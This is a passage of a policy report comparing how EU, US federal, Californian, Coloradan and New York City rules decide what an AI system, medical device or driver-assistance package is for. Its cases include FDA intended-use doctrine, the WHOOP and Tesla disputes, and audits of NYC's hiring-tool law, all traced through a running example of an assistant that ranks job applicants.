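- **Consistent limits:** The company advertises the assistant for drafting, summarising and spreadsheets. The website, help pages, sales slides and terms all tell customers not to evaluate job applicants with it, and they exclude the other high-risk uses just as concretely. The assistant still ranks CVs if someone asks.

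The model is the same in all three cases, and the employer pastes in the same 200 applications. The readings of the law give these results for the assistant:

| Campaign | Wording of the draft | The draft as BSA describes it | The rule BSA prefers | The draft as abeldantas reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | High-risk | High-risk | Probably not high-risk; the employer becomes the provider | High-risk |
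| Mixed message | High-risk | High-risk | Unclear, because the terms and the advertising conflict | High-risk |
| Consistent limits | Not high-risk | High-risk, because the assistant can still rank applicants | Not high-risk; the employer becomes the provider | Probably high-risk unless the assistant refuses such requests |

The mixed message is the easiest case to decide. Even without the guidelines, an authority could point to the shortlist on the company's website. In its submission, the association asks authorities to consider contract terms, but it does not argue that they should outweigh advertising for the forbidden use.

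Paragraph 12 may go beyond the Act if it covers the "everything" campaign. The company has never mentioned hiring, so an authority would have to rely on the slogan and the assistant's obvious capabilities. If the authority succeeds, the assistant was high-risk from the start, the company is its provider, the employer is only a deployer, and the applicants are entitled to learn that the employer used it. If the authority fails, the employer may have the provider's duties instead.

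The company could comply in principle, but for an unrestricted assistant this would be an enormous task. It would have to manage the risks of hiring, grading, credit scoring and every other listed use the assistant is suited to, a burden that Hacker, Engel and Mauer criticised in 2023. Most companies would probably limit their marketing instead, and perhaps offer a separate, compliant product for recruiters. Paragraph 12 may therefore change how companies advertise without leading to many more conformity assessments.

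Consistent limits would help applicants only if customers followed them. A recruiter who already uses the assistant for emails may never read the help pages, and the company gains nothing by checking. Under the draft's wording, whether the 180 rejected applicants are protected then depends on whether the employer's own use counts as a new purpose, which is unsettled. BSA holds that it always does, even if one recruiter tried the assistant once. That reading would formally close the gap, but the duties would fall on the party least able to test the model.

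### The final guidelines

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. Uuk (2026), in the fortnightly *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November, reports other new Commission documents but no final classification guidelines. There is therefore no revised paragraph 12 to compare with the draft, and the Commission could still keep, narrow or delete the disputed sentence.

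The critics now also have a more formal channel. The Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November, and Uuk reports that the co-chair for non-commercial members is Laura Lázaro Cabrera, a deputy director of CDT Europe. Meanwhile, providers have only the draft to guide them as they write the marketing for their assistants.

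## How do regulators of medical software and self-driving cars look behind the maker's label?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's advertising can outweigh the exclusions in its terms, but the evidence is still mostly the provider's own words. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, can also consider other evidence. It has had a regulation on how to establish a product's purpose since 1952, and courts have applied it to many sellers who labeled a product for one use but expected buyers to use it for another. Regulators of self-driving cars depend more on what the maker says. The standard that sorts driving automation into levels relies on the manufacturer's design intent, and the US authorities that doubted Tesla's account of its software have mostly acted on its advertising and on crashes involving its cars.

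### Objective intent

US law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software that fits the definition often needs the FDA's permission before sale. Most AI devices got that permission through a procedure called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test results to one already lawfully on sale. These requirements don't apply to a product with no medical intended use.

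21 CFR 801.4 defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators and courts infer this intent from evidence, so nobody has to prove what the managers privately thought. *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), the Federal Register notice for the FDA's latest amendment to the regulation, collects decades of cases. In one, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs labelled as incense and "not for human consumption". The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information, and the jury convicted every defendant.

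Claims, including labels, advertisements and spoken statements, are the most familiar evidence of intended use. Even a product's name can count. The FDA gives the example of "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. Claims matter most when a product does nothing medical by itself. In a 1963 case, honey counted as a drug because its seller promoted it as a remedy for various diseases.

The regulation also lists a product's design or composition as evidence of its intended use. If a company sells a stent (a small tube that holds a body passage open) for one purpose but makes it in a size that suits another, the size is evidence of the other purpose. The FDA applies the idea to software too. If a company builds a function into a device but locks it, the FDA might not review that function, but the company needs any required permission before unlocking it.

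The circumstances of a sale can establish a product's intended use even if the seller makes no claim about it. In a case about balloons of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) sold in the car park at a rock concert, the court noted that the lack of a label might even strengthen the case, because buyer and seller both knew what the gas was for. In another case, a maker of surgeons' gloves denied that it intended them for medical procedures. The court found that the gloves were medical devices, since the maker's only customer was the US government, which bought them only for medical use.

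The FDA has also relied on a seller's correspondence, marketing memos and training sessions. A company's private expectations do not matter under the AI Act, but under the FDA's approach an internal memo about employers using the assistant to rank applicants could count against its provider.

Some companies have argued that only promotional claims should count toward a product's intended use. The FDA replies that a seller could then escape regulation by making no claims, or false ones. In one of its examples, a man imported the active ingredient of some cough medicines and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died within four months. Because the ingredient was not a controlled substance, prosecutors could not use the drug laws that cover heroin or cocaine, and relied instead on the law the FDA enforces.

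Most of these sellers used labels to disguise what their products were for. The cases establish that a label does not settle a product's purpose, but they are weaker guidance when a company sincerely excludes a use and its customers ignore the exclusion.

### Does knowing about a use mean intending it?

American doctors may lawfully use an approved product for an unapproved purpose, which is called off-label use. Manufacturers often know about it. Until 2021, the "knowledge provision" in the device regulation required a manufacturer that knew of such a use to supply adequate labelling for it. Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer who writes for an FDA law blog, points out in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) that a company needs clearance or approval before it can add such a use to its label. A company could therefore break the law by continuing to sell a lawful product after learning that doctors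 used it off-label.

The FDA proposed deleting the knowledge provision in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a final rule that, in Shapiro's view, kept the provision and arguably strengthened it. After a petition against the rule, the FDA delayed it, then postponed it indefinitely in March 2018. The FDA proposed a new version in September 2020 and adopted it on 2 August 2021, without the knowledge provision. It no longer regards a firm as intending an unapproved use of a lawfully marketed device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way.

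The next dispute was over the word "solely". Shapiro's firm wanted the FDA to remove it, so that a company's knowledge of off-label use would never count as evidence of intended use. Another commenter wanted knowledge to count only where off-label use was widespread and the company's promotion was a main cause. The FDA rejected both proposals, so knowledge can still support a case together with other evidence. Suppose a company learns from its sales data that hospitals use half of its stents in an unapproved procedure. That knowledge alone does not create a new intended use. But if the company also repeatedly sends sales staff to doctors who perform only that procedure, the FDA could consider the visits and the knowledge together and conclude that the company intended the use. Shapiro doubts that the FDA would bring a case over lawful off-label use without significant unlawful promotion.

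A footnote in the Federal Register notice excludes products "not already legally marketed" for at least one medical use from the protection. The protection exists because a licensed doctor judges whether an off-label use suits a particular patient, and the FDA generally tries not to interfere with that judgement. A general chatbot has no approved medical use, so its maker can't rely on the protection, and the FDA can give more weight to what the maker knows.

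In the hiring case, the doctrine would let an authority consider the assistant's records, the provider's internal discussions and any feature that seems designed for shortlisting. It would also give providers a reason not to collect such records. The medical exception would be a poor model for employers, because no licensing body has checked that a recruiter can judge when to ignore the instructions.

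### Can a chatbot follow the FDA's limits?

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that helps health professionals make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Danzis and Dworkin (2026) summarise in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must display or analyse medical information, give recommendations to professionals, and let them review the basis for those recommendations independently. Software that advises patients does not qualify, and the FDA has treated advice in a time-critical emergency as a device function because a doctor has no time to check it.

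A company might try to keep a chatbot within these limits by instructing it to follow them. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model in the prompt that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. They also told it that it could support a professional's decisions but not replace or direct them, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

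The researchers then made three requests in each chat. They asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency, and finally pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke and opioid overdose. They repeated each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 responses per model to each request. The table converts their percentages into counts of responses that broke the rules.

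| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Emergency, after the intern's plea | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Llama-3's zero in the first row counts only final answers. In four chats it began to give device-like advice on preventive care, then replaced it with a refusal. The plea did not make the models less compliant. An ordinary question about an emergency was enough to elicit device-like advice, and the rates of such advice were somewhat lower after the plea.

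Breaking the rules may have been better for the patient. In the opioid scenario, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which reverses an overdose. A patient could die if a model refused to give this advice. Weissman and colleagues report that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their table of examples, which lists aspirin as Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

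The experiment was small and the models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The final version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025 under a more cautious title, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. "Device-like" is the better term, because giving this kind of advice doesn't by itself make a chatbot a device. The result matters more as evidence of intent, because a company that knows its instruction failed in every emergency would struggle to argue that the instruction shows what the product is for. A company that instructs its assistant not to rank job applicants could have the same problem.

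### A blood-pressure reading on a fitness band

The FDA applied the doctrine to a consumer product in July 2025. WHOOP, which sells fitness wristbands, had added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. Users calibrate it once with an ordinary cuff, and it estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The definition of a device excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

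The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) rejected this argument. Its main reason was that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to produce one is intended for diagnosis. The FDA had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices although their labels did not mention diagnosis. It also cited WHOOP's advertising of "medical-grade" insights and a dial with green, yellow and orange zones. The FDA did not accept that the feature was low-risk, because a reading that is wrongly low could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment.

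The FDA held that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design, and added that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Realized function served here as evidence about intended use, because what customers did showed that the disclaimers had failed.

*Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), by three lawyers, called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told a congressional committee weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP kept the feature running. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance, under which no bodily measurement automatically makes a product a medical device. A non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product under certain conditions. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists several: the output must be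 only for wellness, pose no safety risk and not substitute for an authorised device.

Danzis and Dworkin describe this as a move from what a product measures to what its maker claims. They also point out that the guidance puts companies in an awkward position, because a wearable should not show clinical-looking values unless the company has validated them, but the company may not advertise clinical accuracy. The company may tell users that seeing a professional could help when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease.

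In June 2026 the FDA closed the case, stating in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature. WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that it would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication. A customer with hypertension can still read an estimate every morning and act on it. The changes to the dial and labelling may lead fewer people to do so, but neither the letter nor the guidance requires WHOOP to check whether they do.

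The FDA exercised "enforcement discretion", a policy of not applying the rules, without deciding that the feature is not a device. A later administration could withdraw that policy. The letter covers only WHOOP's feature as modified.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and the chatbot uses the data to answer their questions. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the service as support for medical care and says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the San Francisco radio station KALW (2026). Anthropic has a similar disclaimer for Claude's health features, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

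In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer does not work because the FDA can consider how customers use a product and how the company designed it. They expect people to ask about a lingering cough or a suspicious mark on the skin to avoid paying for a doctor. If OpenAI does not build in restrictions against this, they argue, the omission is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

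The FDA's 2021 notice supports their argument in one respect. ChatGPT Health has no approved medical use, so OpenAI can't rely on the rule that knowing about a use is not enough on its own to establish intended use, and its own figure shows that it knows about extensive health-related use. The exclusion for decision-support software doesn't help OpenAI either, because it covers only advice to professionals. OpenAI would have to argue that the service is for general health information or a healthy lifestyle. That is plausible when a user asks about sleep or prepares for an appointment, but much less so when a user uploads a blood test and asks what is wrong.

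However, the argument from missing restrictions goes too far. By the same reasoning, any search engine or general assistant that doesn't block medical questions would be a medical device. A restriction would also have to distinguish requests to explain a diagnosis from requests to make one, and people use nearly the same words for both. A narrower argument would rely on the chatbot's connection to medical records. OpenAI built that connection specifically for health questions, so it is stronger evidence of intent than the chatbot's general ability to answer them.

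The students also argue that the FDA should be obliged to act, but courts are unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using approved drugs for lethal injections, an unapproved use. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. So even if ChatGPT Health is legally a device, the classification may have no practical effect while the FDA chooses not to act.

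MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall within the FDA's purview, although patient groups and researchers want more oversight. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc received a 510(k) clearance letter in December 2025 and describes its product as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models. The spokesperson and UpDoc may differ over which part of the product the clearance covers.

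In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in medical devices and received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). One idea in its discussion paper is to assess these products somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by checks in clinical practice. Under that approach the FDA would evaluate the final product "as configured and intended to be deployed", not the underlying model, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper is about generative AI in medical devices, so it does not cover when a chatbot with a disclaimer counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Considerations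 for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page also stresses that the paper proposes no change of policy.

### The narrower European rule for devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives less room to look past the manufacturer. Like the 1993 directive, it defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's own material, to which it adds the clinical evaluation, and it does not mention customers' actual use. Its preamble states that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in health care. The Court of Justice took a similar approach under the older directive in 2012, after Brain Products complained that its competitor BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical signals from the brain without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi said that the system was not for medical use, and the court held that a product needs no certification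 as a device if its manufacturer does not intend it for medical purposes, even if it measures a bodily function.

The ability to record brain signals might have been strong evidence of a medical purpose under the FDA's reasoning in the WHOOP letter. The FDA's 2026 guidance is closer to the European position, at least for wearables. The two systems still differ over a sincere but ineffective disclaimer. An EU authority needs something in the manufacturer's own material that contradicts the disclaimer, while the FDA may also cite the product's design and customers.

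Some European researchers want regulators to give more weight to what a product does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, argues that regulators should treat chatbots with therapy-like functions as medical devices, and cites documented harms, including suicides. On that view, a chatbot that conducts something like a therapy session would need evidence of safety even if its maker called it a companion.

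### Driving levels and who assigns them

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 covers warnings and brief interventions. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the system watches the road under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within its limits, which might be one city in good weather, and Level 5 has no such limits.

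The levels in SAE J3016 describe how the system and the human divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that covers 500 miles without a mistake remains Level 2 because its maker still expects the driver to watch, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even if it crashes every week. The 2021 edition of J3016 states that the manufacturer's design intent determines the level and that no set of tests can establish it conclusively.

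This makes sense for engineers, who need to know what each part of a car is supposed to do. It becomes a problem when a law attaches duties to the levels. California requires a permit for testing Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicles on public roads, and permit holders must train their test drivers and report collisions. A manufacturer that declares its system to be Level 2 has none of these duties.

Tesla sells a driver-assistance package that was for years named "Full Self-Driving Capability". In late 2020 it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the package's city-driving feature was Level 2 and would remain so at general release. Meanwhile its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that the cars would soon drive themselves. William Widen and Philip Koopman argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022) that Tesla had misapplied J3016, the standard that defines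 these levels. J3016 assigns a test vehicle the level its designers are aiming for, even if a safety driver sits behind the wheel. If Tesla was developing a car that needed no driver, its customers were testing a Level 4 prototype.

Their argument resembles the FDA's concept of objective intent, since it sets the maker's public statements and development plans against its formal declaration. Tesla could reply that it intended the released version for an attentive driver, and that a later version might have a different level. J3016 has no procedure for deciding between these readings, because SAE does not check levels. In January 2022, after reports and videos of dangerous driving, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the software needed a permit. The case it later brought was about the product's name.

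### California's case against the names

In July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It asked for action against the licences under which Tesla makes and sells cars in the state. The DMV objected that the advertising suggested the cars could drive themselves when they could not, so its accusation did not depend on their level of automation. Tesla answered that it told drivers to pay attention on its website and in its manuals, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting.

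A medical disclaimer like WHOOP's is meant to keep a product out of a regulated class while its design and advertising attract customers who want the medical function. Similarly, Tesla's Level 2 declaration kept its software out of the class that requires permits, while the software's name attracted customers who wanted an autonomous car. In both cases a small warning contradicted the product's most visible feature, and the regulator did not think the warning was enough.

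An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, found the advertising misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it would not suspend the sales licence. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely.

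The case took more than three years and changed what Tesla calls its software, but it did not change the software's automation level or add any testing or reporting duties for Tesla. Better names may still make the roads safer if they lead drivers to pay more attention, but the DMV's order did not require anyone to measure that.

### Reports of crashes

The federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has more direct information about use. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting by declaring its system Level 2. Because of the 30-second window, a company also can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system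 switched itself off just before the collision.

The declared level still affects which crashes companies must report. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if its only notable consequence is that the car was towed away, while the rules for higher levels remain broader. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Compliance depends on the company's own records, and in August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

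These reports inform NHTSA's decisions about ordering recalls for safety defects. Under US law, a defect can include a failure to allow for misuse that the manufacturer should expect. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that the system had not done enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether those changes were sufficient. In October 2025, the agency began investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

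NHTSA therefore doesn't have to prove that Autopilot is a Level 3 system before it can act on how people use it. Under the AI Act, foreseeable misuse matters much less for the hiring assistant as long as it stays outside the high-risk class. If the Act worked like US defect law, an authority could require changes to the assistant, whatever its class, once its records showed that employers were ignoring the ban on using it for hiring. The drawback of the US approach is that NHTSA acted after the crashes, and Autopilot had been on the road since 2015.

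Tesla has since declared a higher level for its taxi service, which began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a version of the same software and, at first, an employee in the passenger seat. It reports crashes in these taxis to NHTSA as involving automated driving systems, and crashes in customers' cars as involving Level 2 systems. Tesla could not offer a driverless taxi while telling regulators that a driver must always watch the road. It has no such reason to declare a higher level for customers' cars, because it can market them with the promise of autonomy and leave the responsibility with the driver.

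## Which laws already trigger on use, effect or reach, and have they worked?

US regulators of medical software and cars use evidence about customers to test a maker's claims. Under several newer laws, duties depend on the part a system plays in a decision, its effect on people, the relationship it can sustain with a user, or the number of people it reaches, regardless of the maker's intentions. Among the laws written for AI, New York City's hiring rule has the longest record, which is poor.

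### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool". Such a tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, which the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The maker's stated purpose is irrelevant, so a general assistant whose terms forbid use in hiring can still be covered once an employer relies on its ranking of candidates.

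The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer meets the test if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that interviews the assistant's top 20 without opening the other applications relies on the output alone. If the ranking, work experience and a written test each count for a third, the law does not apply, because the ranking has no more weight than the other two.

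An employer that meets the test must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Because these steps come before the first ranking, the employer has to decide beforehand how heavily it will rely on the tool. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

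The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would omit an age disparity in which 3 of 100 older applicants and 17 of 100 younger ones get interviews, a ratio below 0.2.

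### Why researchers couldn't measure violations

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Their searches and the researchers' follow-up emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report (5%) and 12 a notice (4%). Only 11 employers in the whole sample had both.

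These figures don't measure how often employers break the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is hiding a bad result. It may also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or sent the notice by email. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

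The cause is that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use. The three-part test depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Applicants can't see that weight, and the employer never has to report it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law did change some behaviour. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

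Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. An audit with a low impact ratio is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's fines. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, though the study can't prove this. Its sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of shop or warehouse staff may behave differently.

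The later search by Gerchick and colleagues took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits published up to November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Tracking software doesn't always score people, so the comparison overstates how many audits are missing. Still, it is hard to believe that only about 2% of these companies give weight to a score.

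Many of the audits also lack data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose that in the example above another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and none of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 120 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. The employer could publish 0.8 in either case, and no one would know the true ratio.

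### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited how the department enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

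The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies had posted the results. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, so neither could show how many employers wrongly consider themselves outside the law.

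The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the way the law works would produce little such evidence even if violations were common.

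Poor enforcement and employers' discretion both contributed, but the data don't show how much each did. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the department may do so but rarely does. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and a division for data analysis, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which matter more here than better complaint forms because the evidence is in employers' records of how they chose people.

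Wright and colleagues would reduce the discretion by tying the law's scope to "the purpose of the system", a phrase they use quite differently from "intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act. Their definition would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result or what the maker says about the system. The assistant would therefore be covered when it ranked the 200 applicants. Employers would lose their main way to avoid the law, but they would also need an audit for rankings they had barely looked at.

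### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it applied. The new statute, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, whereas the 2024 act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in such decisions.

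*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists three duties for a lender. A bank has to tell customers that it uses AI in decisions affecting them, show refused customers the data that the AI used, and offer a way to correct mistakes. The second duty arises only after a refusal, so it reaches the customers with the most reason to check the decision. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents the revision as a shift from the technology towards real-world outcomes. But a bank whose model is accurate and fair has to make the same disclosures, so the trigger is still the system's role in the decision.

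As in New York, the company first decides for itself whether it is covered. The state attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 would limit that choice with a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asks for the presumption to be narrowed to match the statute. It also complains that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups have asked for stronger rules. The presumption may be the most important part of the dispute because it could require a company to show that it did not rely on its software, whereas in New York an employer's silence proves nothing.

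Whether the law will be enforced on time is less certain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier act in April. That report comes from a small news site, and the Chamber's comments, published later in October, still treat 1 January as the effective date.

California's rules on automated decision-making, made under its consumer privacy act, also apply to most businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the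 authority to change the decision. The business has to notify people before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

The rules apply only to businesses that the privacy act covers, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $27 million. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may therefore fall outside the rules. Separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, are much broader. They apply discrimination law to software that merely "facilitates" a human decision and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

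Small differences in the recruiter's behaviour produce different results under the three laws:

| What the recruiter does with the assistant's ranking | New York City | Colorado | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews the top 20 and opens no other application | Covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered, if the employer is large enough |
| Counts the ranking, experience and a written test equally | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered if a person properly assesses all three |
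| Reads all 200 applications, then replaces five choices because of the ranking | Covered, because the ranking overruled a person | Probably covered | Not covered |

The provider's ban on using the system for hiring makes no difference in any of these cases. But the recruiter may be the only person who knows which row applies, and a company that wants to avoid the duties can describe its process as the one in the second row. Some companies would actually switch to that process, which would benefit applicants, but an applicant couldn't tell them from companies that only claimed to have switched.

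### Effect as a trigger in Article 5

Among other practices, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply where the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because of the word "or", an authority can act without proving that anyone planned the distortion, and a harmless intended purpose is no defence. The manipulation ban still requires some intention, since it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Under the Act's preamble, an intention to distort behaviour should also not be presumed when the cause lies in outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

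An effect is hard to prove because it depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose a companion app answers a user's goodbye with a reproachful message and then offers a paid upgrade. The company shows the message to 10,000 users chosen at random and leaves it out for another 10,000. If 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second buy the upgrade, the message probably caused about 200 purchases, but nobody can tell which of the 600 buyers would have refused without it. The Act helps a little by covering harm to groups as well as to individuals. An authority would still have to show that the harm was significant, which is easier for someone pushed into debt than for someone who paid for one month.

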